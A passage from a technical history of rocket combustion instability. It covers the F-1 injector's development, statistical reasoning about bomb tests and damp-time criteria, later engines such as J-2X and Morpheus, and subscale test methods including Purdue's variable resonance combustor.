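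Engineers first tried to eliminate the spontaneous instabilities. They suspected that the flow through the injector holes was pulsing and that waves in the propellant passages made this worse, so they fitted dams, flow diverters and inserts in those passages. They also added flame arresters, because burning inside the fuel grooves had damaged several injectors. By June 1963 no 5U injector with these parts had gone unstable on its own. But the parts did not help any injector recover from the disturbance caused by a bomb, and Rocketdyne removed the passage modifications after other changes had improved stability.

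### Larger fuel holes

The first change that improved results in the bomb tests came from research at Princeton. Crocco and his colleagues had found that sideways shifts of the sprays could sustain a spinning wave only if the propellants burned close to the injector. Fuel that entered more slowly and in larger drops would burn further downstream. In a small test motor, the improvement was greatest when the oxygen entered three times as fast as the fuel.

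In the baffled 5U, the two liquids entered at about the same speed. Rocketdyne widened the fuel holes from 4.04 to 7.14 millimetres without changing the total flow, which slowed the fuel from 46 to 16 metres per second. The injector had never shown any tendency to recover from a bomb, but with the wider holes it recovered in an average of 420 milliseconds, with a spread of 368 either way. Widening the holes again, to 8.89 millimetres, reduced the average to 200 milliseconds and the spread to 150. The averages are rough because the results varied so much, but the change from no recovery to recovery is unlikely to be due to chance.

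Measurements on single pairs of holes supported the Princeton reasoning. The average drop was 155 micrometres wide with 4.04-millimetre holes and 329 micrometres wide with 7.14-millimetre holes. A drop's evaporation time rises roughly with the square of its width, so the larger drops would last more than four times as long.

Thomson instead said that wider holes made the fuel side "soft", so its flow recovered more slowly than the oxygen flow after a disturbance. The two flows then no longer surged together or released their energy at the same moment. His explanation and the Princeton one predict the same benefit from wider holes, so the firings described so far cannot distinguish between them.

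A later experiment counts somewhat against Thomson. Rocketdyne compared two nearly identical injectors, one with an extra ring behind the fuel holes that made the fuel side stiffer by raising its pressure drop from 931 to 1,689 kilopascals. In nine bomb tests of each, the stiffer injector recovered in 40 milliseconds on average and the other in 108. Engineers concluded that a stable injector needed a high fuel-side pressure drop as well as large holes. Yet the injector they selected for the next flight-rating test, the most stable design they had chosen up to then, had a drop of only 655 kilopascals.

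### Moving the fuel spray downstream

Fuel jets that lean toward each other by 15 degrees collide about a third farther from the plate than jets that lean by 20, so reducing their angle while leaving the oxygen jets unchanged was another way to delay the burning. When Rocketdyne did this, the average damp time fell from 183 to 27 milliseconds, and the longest from 530 to 50.

Oefelein and Yang present the drop from 183 to 27 milliseconds as the effect of the angle, but the fuel was also slower in the later firings, at 17 metres per second instead of 23, and engineers already knew that slower fuel helped. The firings at about 46 metres per second give a cleaner comparison. At that speed, an injector with 20-degree jets showed no tendency to recover, while one with 15-degree jets recovered in 149 milliseconds on average. The smaller angle evidently helped by itself, though perhaps by less than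 the earlier drop suggests.

Rocketdyne also tried the wider holes and then the smaller angle on flat-faced injectors, hoping to avoid the complications of cooling baffles. Neither change let a flat-faced injector recover.

### The oxygen jets beside the baffles

The next large improvement came from the few holes that lay alongside the radial baffles, the blades that ran outward like spokes. Thomson recalled that fuel collected along the edges of the baffles and could explode when a wave reached it. Rocketdyne tried several changes to the oxygen jets there, using the preliminary flight-rating injector and ignoring the later pressure surges when it timed the recoveries:

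| Oxygen jets next to the radial baffles | Average damp time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 |
| Angled away from the baffle | 6 |
| Larger hole on the baffle side | 10 |
| Angled away, with the larger hole | 14 |
| Removed | 132 |

Each change helped on its own, but the two together were hardly better than no change. Some of these averages come from only three or four firings, so part of this result may be scatter. Still, it was a reason not to assume that the benefits of two modifications would add up.

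Angling the oxygen away from the baffles also worked on other injectors. In the design that became the flight-rating injector, it cut damp times from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13. Oefelein and Yang call it the factor most responsible for that injector's stability, but they report that the finished injector's damp time averaged 46 milliseconds over seven tests. Its designers had also included the larger holes, although recovery had slowed in other firings as those holes grew.

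### Surges and wall coolant

Many of the long damp times had a separate cause, "resurging." After a bomb went off, the 500-hertz oscillation often faded and then returned in repeated bursts, at roughly 100 to 160 bursts a second. This explains why the same injector could recover in 10 milliseconds on one firing and take 530 on another.

Much of the trouble came from liquid fuel that waves threw off the chamber wall, so by mid-1964 Rocketdyne had reduced the wall film's share of the fuel from 10.9 to 4.6 percent. The surges became much less common, and the engine became more efficient because more of its fuel burned in the main flow. Firings of the smaller H-1 indicated that 3 to 4 percent was enough to protect the wall.

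Late in 1964, engineers trying to eliminate the remaining surges extended an existing model of chugging to include the oxygen feed system. They calculated that the engine, with its flight-rating injector, was close to instability at 150 hertz. According to a later volume of Rocketdyne's *History*, the model predicted that raising the oxygen-side pressure drop to 380 pounds per square inch, about 2.6 megapascals, would make the injector stable. The modified injector reached 350 pounds per square inch, and the surges continued. Because the pressure drop fell short of the target, the test did not strictly refute the model, but it did not support it either.

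The main versions of the baffled injector compare as follows. Combustion efficiency here is the chamber pressure that a given propellant flow produces, as a percentage of the theoretical value. Specific impulse is thrust divided by the weight of propellant burned each second.

| Injector | Fuel velocity (m/s) | Fuel used as wall coolant (%) | Damp time (milliseconds) | Combustion efficiency (%) | Specific impulse (seconds) |
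|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baffled 5U, late 1962 | 46 | 9.6 | no recovery | 93.1 | 252.4 |
| Preliminary flight-rating, June 1963 | 23 | 10.9 | 108 on average | 91.5 | 256.5 |
| Flight-rating, January 1965 | 17 | 4.6 | 46 on average | 93.8 | 264.5 |
| Flight, September 1966 | 17 | 3.2 | within 45 | 94.3 | 265.4 |

### The price in efficiency

The F-1 had to achieve a specific impulse of about 260 seconds at sea level. In mid-1963 the flat-faced 5U injector reached 261 seconds, but the baffled version reached only 252 because some of the fuel had to cool the baffles. These figures suggest that baffles reduced specific impulse by 9 seconds, or thrust from the same propellant by 3.4 percent. That estimate is uncertain, however, because Oefelein and Yang elsewhere give 243 seconds for the original flat-faced unit.

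Rocketdyne could have had a stable engine much sooner if efficiency had not mattered. It found several changes that quickly damped the oscillations set off by a test bomb, but rejected them because they made the engine less efficient.

| Rejected change | Damp time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sloping ring in the corner between injector and wall, with a three-compartment baffle | under 20 milliseconds | efficiency of 89 percent, specific impulse of 239 seconds |
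| Oxygen injected at 68.5 metres per second | 14 milliseconds or less in six tests | lower efficiency, oxygen-side pressure drop of 5.1 megapascals |
| Outer rings of holes removed, leaving a gap of 9 centimetres at the wall | 7 milliseconds on average in three tests | a significant loss of performance |

With the sloping ring, each engine would have produced about 10 percent less thrust than the final F-1 from the same propellant flow. Across the five engines of a Saturn V, the loss would have equaled half an engine's thrust. The faster oxygen would also have needed a different pump, because chamber pressure plus the pressure drop came to nearly 13 megapascals and the F-1's oxygen pump delivered 11.

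The conflict continued to the end of the programme. One late injector, X033, had holes of different sizes across its face to spread the propellants more evenly. According to Rocketdyne, its specific impulse was about 1.5 seconds higher than that of the flight-rating injector. In its third test, a bomb set off an oscillation that lasted until the chamber pressure fell at shutdown. The flight engine used a milder version, with the mixture varied only from the centre outward.

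The flight injector was stable and still beat the required specific impulse by about 5 seconds. Calculations suggested that it could have reached at most about 287 seconds, some 8 percent more than it achieved. Oefelein and Yang attribute most of the lost performance to incomplete mixing of fuel and oxygen vapor. Stabilizing the injector probably caused some of this loss, since coarse drops evaporate late and leave the vapor less distance in which to mix.

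### The flight engine and its buzz

In late 1964 the F-1 passed its flight-rating demonstration by damping three bomb disturbances within 100 milliseconds, the limit at the time. By November 1965 Rocketdyne had completed the stability demonstrations for the final limit of 45 milliseconds. Engines with the flight injector then accumulated 703 tests and 61,564 seconds of firing at full thrust. McCutcheon reports that all 65 engines flown on Saturn V rockets worked.

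Rocketdyne also fired the flight injector at thrusts from about 20 percent below the rated value to about 20 percent above. The injector damped disturbances fastest near the rated chamber pressure and mixture ratio, as one would expect, since engineers had adjusted it through hundreds of firings at those conditions. This gave them little reason to assume the same stability in an engine designed for different conditions.

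One remaining oscillation was a mild 500-hertz "buzz" that appeared when Rocketdyne changed the oxygen holes from groups of three to pairs and increased the angle between the jets. It usually started spontaneously and seldom did damage, but in a poorly damped chamber it could set off destructive waves. To suppress it, the flight-rating injector had 270 small splitters in its oxygen passages and 40 dams in its baffles. These reduced the buzz but did not eliminate it, and later changes to the passages allowed engineers to remove the splitters.

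Nobody established what caused the buzz. Its pressure pattern matched the first tangential mode, but longer baffles had little effect, which suggested that it was more than a weak version of the usual instability. One hypothesis was that oxygen evaporating quickly between the jets kept hot gas from flowing back steadily, so the propellants burned in pulses. To test this, engineers added 146 pairs of holes that brought fuel and oxygen together directly, so that ignition would depend less on the returning gas. The buzz weakened but did not stop. In 1967, when the engine was already qualified for crewed flight, William Brennan of Rocketdyne told an engineering society that the causes of combustion instability were "still not completely understood".

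### Were there really 210 designs?

Oefelein and Yang's table of Rocketdyne's firings lists 1,976 tests of 32 combinations of injector and baffle, including injectors without baffles. The true number of different injectors must be higher than 32, because engineers altered hole sizes, angles and coolant flows within a single combination. Popular accounts often say Rocketdyne tested 210 injector designs. McCutcheon gives this figure and describes it as 15 baffle designs and 14 injector configurations, so it appears to be the number of possible pairings (15 × 14) rather than a count of the designs tested.

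Project First mostly refined a single design. About two-thirds of the tests (1,307) used one combination, a modified 5U pattern with a particular 13-compartment baffle, and another 471 used close relatives of it. Fourteen of the 32 combinations were fired only once or twice, and the coaxial pattern common in hydrogen engines was fired 17 times. The results therefore cannot show that the most-tested design was the best available.

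The same caution applies to the project's firmest rule, that no injector without baffles ever recovered from a bomb. Fewer than 30 of the 1,976 tests used an injector without baffles. The rule has other support, because flat-faced injectors failed even with the modifications that had worked on baffled ones, and the H-1 firings gave the same result. However, this evidence covers only engines of this family.

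### Theory, small rigs and "barnyard philosophy"

Thomson described the method as "a lot of theoretical ideas and a lot of barnyard philosophy". The record mostly supports that description, though theory contributed more to some changes than to others. The Princeton research pointed to slower fuel and later burning before Rocketdyne had a full-scale injector that could recover from a bomb. The smaller H-1 indicated how little wall coolant the F-1 needed. Single-element spray measurements led to the change in fuel angle. Rocketdyne's two-dimensional test chambers, which represented a slice of the engine, helped explain how the propellants behaved.

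This work suggested the direction of a design change but rarely its size. The small Princeton motor did best when the oxygen moved three times as fast as the fuel. At full scale, the disturbance died out fastest at an oxygen-to-fuel velocity ratio of about four, but the flight engine used 2.4 to meet efficiency and pump pressure requirements. The same reasoning did not predict that slowing the fuel would have no benefit with a flat-faced injector.

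Calculation did less well with the details of the hardware. Rocketdyne wrote a program to predict how much propellant each part of the injector would deliver, but its results did not match measurements on the flow bench. The bench measurements also had errors, some of them because people timed the flow into buckets by hand. Another program found that injectors were more stable when their oxygen spray leaned away from the baffles, but engineers had already learned this from firings. Engineers also modeled the 500-hertz oscillation with a combustion delay of 1 millisecond. That is half a cycle at 500 hertz, the delay at which time-lag theory gives the strongest driving, and they knew the frequency from the engine itself.

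Theory and small rigs probably saved Rocketdyne from a much wider search, but the company used full-scale firings to decide every change that went into the engine. Even this testing would have been slow if engineers had waited for instabilities to start on their own. According to NASA, triggering instabilities with bombs replaced the older practice of running hundreds of tests to gather useful statistics.

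## What a bomb test proves, and how many are enough

Suppose a disturbance strong enough to make an engine unstable occurs naturally once in a thousand firings. Engineers would need about 3,000 ordinary firings for a 95 percent chance of seeing the instability, nearly as many as the F-1's whole development took. A bomb creates the disturbance on demand. However, the result strictly applies only to that disturbance, in that engine, at that pressure and mixture ratio, and much of stability rating is about how far engineers can generalize from that result.

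### Bombs, pulse guns and gas

The F-1's charge sat at the side of the chamber in a 15-centimetre case that shielded it from the flame, and it usually went off within a second of the engine reaching steady operation. A pulse gun sits outside the chamber and sends gas from a powder charge through a hole in the wall, so several guns can disturb the engine in turn during one firing. Engineers can also blow a stream of inert gas through the wall, which disturbs the flame for longer but less sharply. In 1966 Rocketdyne compared the three techniques for the US Air Force.

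The position of the charge affects which acoustic modes the test excites. A small charge excites each mode in proportion to that mode's pressure swing at the charge's position. For the first tangential mode, the swing is greatest at the wall and zero on the axis. A charge halfway out excites it about 71 percent as strongly as one at the wall, and a charge on the axis hardly excites it at all. For the first radial mode, the swing on the axis is about 2.5 times that at the wall. An engine that recovers from a bomb in one place may therefore have been tested only weakly for instability in some other mode.

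The first pulse from the F-1's bomb, about 100 percent of the chamber pressure, is not directly comparable with the 11 percent threshold from the Lampoldshausen simulations, because the pulse was local and the simulated waves filled the chamber from the start. The bomb's charge of just under a gram would release only about 4 kilojoules. In a chamber a metre wide and a metre long at the F-1's pressure, a first tangential wave with an amplitude of 10 percent holds about 9 kilojoules, so the bomb's energy could produce a wave of only about 7 percent, even if all of it went into the wave. Any larger wave that fills the chamber has to draw the rest of its energy from the flame, for instance because the blast shatters droplets that then burn all at once.

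### Testing at the edges

In flight, an engine's thrust and mixture ratio vary from their design values, and its propellants warm up in the tanks. *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (Murphy, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) is a standard that the Aerospace Corporation prepared for the US Space Force. It calls the permitted range of thrust and mixture ratio the flight box. The standard requires engineers to run at least two engines throughout the box and at least one engine 2 percent beyond its limits. It also calls for tests in which the engine takes in gas, which has disrupted combustion in the past, particularly in engines fed by tank pressure instead of pumps.

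Propellant temperature matters because it changes the propellant's density, and so the speed at which it enters the chamber. In the *Space shuttle maneuvering engine reusable thrust chamber program*, engineers heated the fuel to the temperature it would have after cooling the chamber wall, then set off bombs across the engine's range of chamber pressures and mixture ratios. Jensen, Dodson and Claflin (1989), in *LOX/Hydrocarbon Combustion Instability Investigation*, combined bomb tests of methane and oxygen with ramps, in which the fuel temperature changed steadily during a firing. A ramp can show the temperature at which stability is lost, whereas a bomb test at a fixed temperature shows only whether the engine passes or fails at that temperature.

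Combining low, middle and high values of chamber pressure, mixture ratio and fuel temperature gives 27 test conditions. Repeating tests or moving the charge adds more tests.

### The damp-time limit in CPIA 655

The guideline that American engineers use to decide whether an engine has recovered is CPIA Publication 655, which M. D. Klem and R. S. Fry wrote in 1997. The Space Force standard adopts its definition of stable operation and its list of test conditions. The limit on damp time depends on the frequency f of the oscillation:

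maximum damp time = 1250/√f milliseconds, with f in hertz

Rocker's *Characterization Of Low-Frequency Combustion Stability Of The Fastrac Engine* attributes this formula to the standards of JANNAF, the joint propulsion committee of the US armed services and NASA. Fastrac was a NASA kerosene and oxygen engine with about 4 percent of the F-1's thrust. Rocker put its first tangential mode at 1,922 hertz, which gives a limit of 29 milliseconds. Any oscillation left after that time also had to be no more than 10 percent of the average chamber pressure.

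The table applies the formula to Fastrac, to an engine the size of the F-1 and to one as small as the Lampoldshausen chamber. The last column assumes that the oscillation must shrink to a tenth of its original amplitude.

| Frequency (hertz) | Maximum damp time (milliseconds) | Cycles in that time | Amplitude lost per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55.9 | 28 | 7.9% |
| 1,922 | 28.5 | 55 | 4.1% |
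| 10,000 | 12.5 | 125 | 1.8% |

The rule is a compromise between a fixed time and a fixed number of cycles. A small engine has to recover sooner than a large one, but it can take more cycles. The F-1's limit of 45 milliseconds was about a fifth shorter than the modern rule allows at 500 hertz. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency, so an estimate of the frequency that is 20 percent too high lowers the limit by only 9 percent.

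### Deciding when the oscillation has died out

A pressure record always shows some fluctuation, so someone has to choose the point at which recovery is complete. Rocker calculated that a 65-hertz oscillation in Fastrac would decay at 68.5 per second, and defined the damp time as the time to fall to half its amplitude, which was 10 milliseconds. Falling to a tenth would take 34 milliseconds. Both are far below the 155-millisecond limit at that frequency, so the choice did not matter for Fastrac. It would matter for a 500-hertz oscillation decaying at 25 per second, which would pass if the damp time were measured to half amplitude (28 milliseconds) but fail if it were measured to a tenth (92 milliseconds).

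Casiano, Kenny and Hulka, in *Combustion Stability Evaluation of Artificial Disturbance Dynamic Response*, acknowledge that CPIA 655 "allows for ambiguous interpretation" and that engineers traditionally relied mainly on judgement. They compare three ways of processing the record. An analyst can isolate the mode of interest, keep that mode and the overtones a strong wave generates, or keep a wide band containing several modes.

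A filter that passes a band only 50 hertz wide keeps ringing for roughly 20 milliseconds after a sharp pulse, even if the chamber has already gone quiet. That is a large part of the 56 milliseconds allowed for the decay at 500 hertz. A filter with a wider band responds faster but lets in more ordinary combustion noise, which can hide the end of the decay.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center developed a statistical rule for the J-2X, a hydrogen and oxygen engine intended for an upper stage. *Signal Processing Methods for Liquid Rocket Engine Combustion Stability Assessments* (Kenny, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes how analysts found the bounds that contained 95 percent of the pressure oscillations before the bomb. They then timed how long the oscillations took to return to those bounds and compared the result with the time recommended by CPIA 655. This makes the verdict repeatable, but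 the verdict also depends on how rough the engine was before the bomb, because a rougher engine has wider bounds and can return to them sooner.

### What a run of clean tests proves

If each test has a probability p of failing, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is 5 percent:

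p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n.

| Tests, all passed | Exact upper bound on failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 14 | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Five clean bomb tests are therefore compatible with an engine that would fail nearly half its tests. All 65 F-1 engines worked in flight, but even that record only puts an upper bound of 4.5 percent on the failure rate if one ignores everything else known about the engine.

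Counting passes and failures discards information. If the limit is 45 milliseconds, recoveries in 10 and 44 milliseconds both count as passes, but the faster one is better evidence. Suppose five tests give damp times averaging 20 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 5. If damp times follow a bell curve, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of future tests would miss the limit. An engineer who only counted passes and failures would need about 60 tests to support that claim.

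The bell-curve assumption can fail badly, as it did for the F-1. Because of resurging, one injector's damp times ranged from 10 to 530 milliseconds at the same design pressure and mixture ratio. A few firings could all have damped quickly, and their small scatter would have made the engine look safe.

A short series of bomb tests can still rule out a very erratic injector. The F-1's flight-rating demonstration used only three bombs, with a damping limit of 100 milliseconds. The erratic injector's damp times averaged 183 milliseconds. If they followed an exponential distribution, it would have met the limit in any one test 42 percent of the time, but in all three only about 7 percent of the time. But an injector that missed the limit in one test out of five would have passed all three about half the time.

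### Conditions, builds and rare triggers

The formula also assumes that every test has the same probability of failure. Sixty bomb tests at the design point don't directly measure the failure rate at low chamber pressure with cold fuel. If engineers spread the 60 tests across 27 conditions, most conditions get two tests, and two passes give an upper bound of 78 percent on the failure rate. To combine results across conditions, engineers need a physical reason to think that stability changes smoothly from one condition to the next.

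Differences between engines of the same design cause a similar problem. Suppose one engine in ten is built with slightly misaligned injector holes and cannot recover from a bomb. Two engines chosen at random have an 81 percent chance of both being sound, in which case bombing each of them a hundred times will not reveal the fault. Murphy and colleagues require four engines for verification overall, but only one or two for combustion stability, depending on which approach in CPIA 655 the engineers follow. They also warn that seemingly trivial hardware changes have had serious unintended consequences, so a change to the injector can make earlier tests irrelevant.

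Bomb tests are most useful for assessing how an engine responds to rare triggers. An engine that recovers from a violent pulse should also recover from a weaker one of the same kind. This holds in the simple model with a single threshold amplitude. But a natural trigger can also change the engine's operating condition while disturbing it. For example, a gas bubble in a fuel line alters the mixture and injection speed for many cycles, which a brief explosion during steady running does not reproduce.

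### Viking, the RD-0110 and Morpheus

The first stage of Europe's Ariane 1 rocket had four Viking engines, which burned a form of hydrazine with nitrogen tetroxide. The first launch, in December 1979, succeeded. During the second, on 23 May 1980, high-frequency instability developed in one engine and the rocket was lost. Engineers modified the injector, and later Arianes also used a different fuel blend, which contained hydrazine hydrate. The third launch, in June 1981, succeeded.

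With one failure in eight engine flights, the underlying failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 50 percent. This makes a repair hard to confirm by firing alone. If the original rate was one in eight, unrepaired engines would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing 23 firings without a failure. If it was one in a hundred, it would take 299 clean firings to reach the same confidence in the repair. The successful launch in 1981 added only four engine flights, so confidence had to come mainly from ground tests and from understanding the cause.

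The Soviet RD-0110, a four-chamber kerosene and oxygen engine for the third stage of the Soyuz rocket, occasionally became unstable as it started. Its designers attached combustible felt ribs to the inside of the chamber wall. The ribs acted as baffles, obstructing sideways gas motion during the start, and then burned away. Checking this kind of repair takes many starts, and longer firings add almost nothing. A bomb set off during steady running would not have revealed the problem either, because the dangerous period had already passed.

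NASA documented a start-up instability in much more detail on Morpheus, an experimental lander whose methane and oxygen engine produced about 22 kilonewtons of thrust. Melcher and Morehead (2014), in *Combustion Stability Characteristics of the Project Morpheus Liquid Oxygen/Liquid Methane Main Engine*, analysed more than 200 firings. Tangential and radial modes began during the vehicle's low-pressure start but never during steady running, even at low power. According to a companion abstract with the same title, modes that began during the start could continue into steady running.

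The likely cause was propellant that entered the chamber as a mixture of liquid and gas. This mixture is less dense than pure liquid, so it has to move faster to deliver the same mass, and the higher injection speed may have triggered the waves. Sound reflected from the ground made the instability worse in vehicle tests. Engineers raised the starting power from about 30 percent to about 50 percent and set temperature limits that kept the oxygen cold and the methane warm at the engine inlet. These measures stopped the instability without a new injector, but the engine's stability depended on operators keeping within the temperature limits.

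Melcher and Morehead could link the instability to injection and chamber pressure because they had many firings with and without it. A programme with ten starts might have seen only one or two instabilities, too few to show a pattern. Even large programmes find some problems late. Murphy and colleagues report that during development of the F-1, the J-2 and the Space Shuttle main engine, the first 80 percent of the tests typically revealed 90 percent of the failures.

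### How recent programmes demonstrate stability

The J-2X tests are an example of a thorough modern stability demonstration. The engine's main chamber had both baffles and acoustic cavities. *Status on the Verification of Combustion Stability for the J-2X Engine* (Casiano, Hinerman and colleagues, 2013) describes bomb tests as the main evidence of stability, with separate requirements to guard against spontaneous instability and rough combustion. Engineers also recorded chugging during start and shutdown.

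Kenny and colleagues looked for spontaneous instability by checking how far a peak in the pressure record stood out and how steady its frequency was. Ordinary combustion noise is spread over many frequencies, whereas a weakly damped acoustic mode produces a narrow peak at a nearly constant frequency. Engineers can use such a peak as a warning before the oscillation becomes dangerous. *Techniques for Liquid Rocket Combustion Spontaneous Stability and Rough Combustion Assessments* compares such measures across three more test programmes, including one on the F-1's gas generator, the small burner that drives the pumps.

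Between June 2011 and April 2014, NASA fired three J-2X development engines 21, 13 and 12 times. *Combustion Stability Verification for the Thrust Chamber Assembly of J-2X Developmental Engines* (Morgan, Hulka and colleagues, 2015) reports that engineers set off bombs in all three and saw no instability in response. Some firings showed weak oscillations at distinct frequencies, which the investigators judged to pose minimal risk. Engineers did not run bomb tests at a few of the planned conditions.

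This is a small statistical sample. With no serious instability in 46 firings, the upper bound on the rate per firing is 6.3 percent. The firings covered only three engines, so the upper bound on the share of engines prone to serious instability is 63 percent. The case for the J-2X therefore rested much more on how it responded to the bombs, and on experience with similar injectors, than on the number of tests.

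Murphy and colleagues recommend planning tests around specific objectives, but concede that such a plan generally has too few samples to demonstrate reliability statistically. To compensate, engineers must show margin by running the engine under harsher conditions than in flight. Each production engine also gets an acceptance firing.

The standard also gives preference to testing complete engines over separate chambers, and the Fastrac tests show why. In 15 successful chamber firings without bombs, six had pressure oscillations of at least 10 percent, mostly at around 500 hertz. Rocker traced the 500-hertz oscillation to a flow-control device in the test stand's fuel line, where vapor bubbles were forming and collapsing violently. Widening the device's throat removed the oscillation. In this case the stand made a stable chamber look unstable, but a stand could also hide an instability that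 appears only with the flight engine's pumps and pipes.

Murphy and colleagues allow analysis to replace testing for some requirements, especially where engineers cannot reproduce flight conditions on the ground. But they require an engine firing for combustion stability, unless the approving authority accepts a chamber test under flight-like conditions.

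## Small-scale experiments and what carries over to a full engine

Full-scale firing is so slow and expensive that designers who rely on it alone must start from earlier designs and experience, as Cavitt, Frederick and Bazarov point out in *Experimental Methodology for Measuring Combustion and Injection-Coupled Responses*. Subscale experiments, which fire a smaller chamber or only a few injection elements, let engineers discard poor injectors sooner. However, an injector that is stable in a small chamber may be unstable in a large one, or vice versa.

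### Why a small chamber is not a small copy

Sound takes less time to cross a narrow chamber than a wide one, so the acoustic frequencies rise as the diameter shrinks. The processes that release heat do not speed up to match, because the time a kerosene drop takes to evaporate depends on the size of the drop, and the distance over which propellants mix depends on the size of the injection element.

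The F-1 and BKD show how large the mismatch can be. BKD is the German Aerospace Center (DLR) research chamber at Lampoldshausen, and its injection elements are about as large as those of a full engine.

| | F-1 | BKD |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber diameter | 1 m | 0.08 m |
| First tangential mode | about 500 Hz | about 10,000 Hz |
| Length of one cycle | 2 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Cycles in a 1-millisecond combustion delay | 0.5 | 10 |
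| Propellant flow | 2,526 kg/s | 6.8 kg/s |
| Flow per square metre of injector | 3,200 kg/s | 1,350 kg/s |
| Side wall per cubic metre of chamber | 4 m² | 50 m² |

In time-lag theory, a delay of half a cycle drives the wave most strongly. If the delays varied by 0.3 milliseconds from drop to drop, the F-1 would still respond much the same. In BKD, that variation would cover three whole cycles, so the average delay would no longer affect whether the wave grew.

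At BKD's frequency, drops would have to evaporate 20 times faster to keep the same timing relative to the wave as in the F-1. Evaporation time is roughly proportional to the square of a drop's diameter, so the diameter would have to be about 4.5 times smaller. But smaller drops also follow the gas more closely and are harder to shatter, which changes how they respond to a wave.

Chemical reaction times depend on temperature and pressure, not on the size of the chamber. According to Rocketdyne, research chemists told the F-1 stability committee in 1962 that reactions were too fast to be a dominant factor near 1,000 hertz. A small chamber may oscillate at 10,000 hertz, where each cycle is a tenth as long, so chemistry that an engineer can ignore in a large engine may matter in a small one.

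Combs and Lawhead (1963), in *Modeling Techniques for Liquid Propellant Rocket Combustion Processes*, concluded that rocket combustion cannot be scaled in the usual sense. A model chamber had to match the full engine's propellant flow per unit of injector area and ratio of chamber area to throat area. To study destructive acoustic modes, it also had to match their frequency in the full engine. In a round chamber with the same propellants, matching the frequency of the first tangential mode requires the same diameter, so the model is no longer small. Experimenters have therefore had to give up some other feature of the engine.

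### Slices of the F-1

To solve this, Rocketdyne built flat chambers that represented a slice of the F-1. It already had a low-pressure chamber with transparent walls, which it had used to model the Atlas, H-1 and Thor-Jupiter engines. That chamber ran at up to 3.4 megapascals, less than half the F-1's pressure. By June 1963 Rocketdyne also had a high-pressure chamber, essentially a radial slice of the F-1, that reached about 7.5 megapascals.

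Tests in the low-pressure chamber suggested that the fuel and oxygen sprays formed separate layers. A wave could then change the mixture around each evaporating drop and make the burning rate fluctuate. Tests in the high-pressure chamber provided much of the evidence that incomplete mixing limited the F-1's efficiency.

In bench tests, sprays from single pairs of F-1 fuel holes had average drop diameters of up to 494 micrometres. Oefelein and Yang report a calculation, based on the high-pressure firings, that only drops of up to about 70 micrometres could travel the first 8 centimetres without shattering. Bench tests can therefore compare one set of holes with another, but they don't show what size of drop burns in the engine.

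In late 1964, Rocketdyne used the high-pressure chamber to study buzz, a mild oscillation that appeared at about 500 hertz in the F-1. With four baffles, the chamber buzzed at about 820 hertz throughout a half-second firing, although the disturbance from a bomb died out within 7 milliseconds. With baffles of a different length, the chamber buzzed at 800 to 900 hertz.

The slice's width probably explains the higher frequency. In other firings of the same series, the compartments between the baffles had a combined width of 51 centimetres, half the F-1's diameter. The lowest sideways wave in a flat chamber of width W has a frequency of c/(2W), where c is the speed of sound. A sound speed of 920 metres per second, which fits the oscillations of flat-faced F-1 injectors, gives about 900 hertz. The slice seems to have reproduced the buzz at its own resonance. It could not reproduce the F-1's most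 destructive oscillation, because a flat chamber has no circumference for a wave to travel around.

### One full-size injector at low pressure

The designers of the RD-170, a Soviet kerosene and oxygen engine, ran small-scale tests that matched the full engine's oscillation frequency but not its pressure. They put a single full-size injector near the wall of a water-cooled chamber to excite tangential waves, and fired it at close to atmospheric pressure. At that pressure the oscillations were too weak to damage the hardware, so a firing could last a long time.

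The method relies on the very high pressure in the real engine. Above its critical temperature and pressure, a fluid has no surface tension and behaves like a dense gas, so drops no longer matter and mixing controls the burning. In principle, experiments can therefore use ordinary gases at low pressure instead of the real propellants.

Cavitt and colleagues designed a rig in Alabama to test the method. They calculated a sound speed of 1,326 metres per second in the RD-170's chamber, which is 380 millimetres wide, and 1,220 in the model's gases. A model 350 millimetres wide therefore has the same first tangential frequency as the engine, about 2,040 hertz. The operator holds the fuel flow constant, sweeps the oxygen flow up and down, and notes where oscillations begin and end. Repeating this at other fuel flows maps the unstable region. The stability margin is the distance from that region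 to the engine's operating point.

The method's main assumption is not quite true even for the RD-170, whose kerosene enters 183 kelvin below its critical temperature. Cavitt and colleagues had to assume that the kerosene heats up and evaporates much faster than it mixes. Testing a single injector also cannot show how neighbouring flames affect each other, and the RD-170 has 271 injectors of at least five designs. Korean researchers tested a cluster of five injectors. They found that recessing the injectors more deeply improved mixing and efficiency but also increased instability, as has happened with other injectors.

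In another Korean project with a more ambitious aim, Sohn, Seol and colleagues (2005) used a model chamber to predict where a full-scale chamber would become unstable (*Hot-Fire Injector Test for Determination of Combustion Stability Boundaries Using Model Chamber*). Cavitt and colleagues were more cautious, writing that even a successful subscale programme would never substitute for full-scale testing.

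### Purdue's sliding oxidizer tube

Researchers at Purdue University avoided the diameter problem by studying waves that run along the chamber. Their Continuously Variable Resonance Combustor has one injector and a 38-centimetre-long chamber, and oscillates at about 1,300 hertz. A catalyst breaks hydrogen peroxide down into oxygen and steam at about 1,030 kelvin. This hot gas flows through a tube into the chamber, where methane burns in it.

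During a firing, the inlet of the oxidizer tube slides forward and halves the tube's length. This shifts the tube's resonance relative to the chamber's and moves the combustor between nearly stable and strongly unstable operation. Yu, O'Hara and colleagues also fired the combustor with the tube fixed at five different lengths and repeated the test at three of them (*Integrated Method for Combustion Stability Prediction*, 2011).

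| Tube length (cm) | Frequency (Hz) | Growth rate (per second) | Limit-cycle amplitude (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.05 | 1,280 | none obtained | 14 |
| 16.51 | 1,260 and 1,290 | 165 and 148 | 241 and 228 |
| 13.97 | 1,300 and 1,330 | 270 and 247 | 221 and 214 |
| 10.16 | 1,370 and 1,410 | 318 and 179 | 131 and 145 |
| 9.53 | 1,360 | 37 | 28 |

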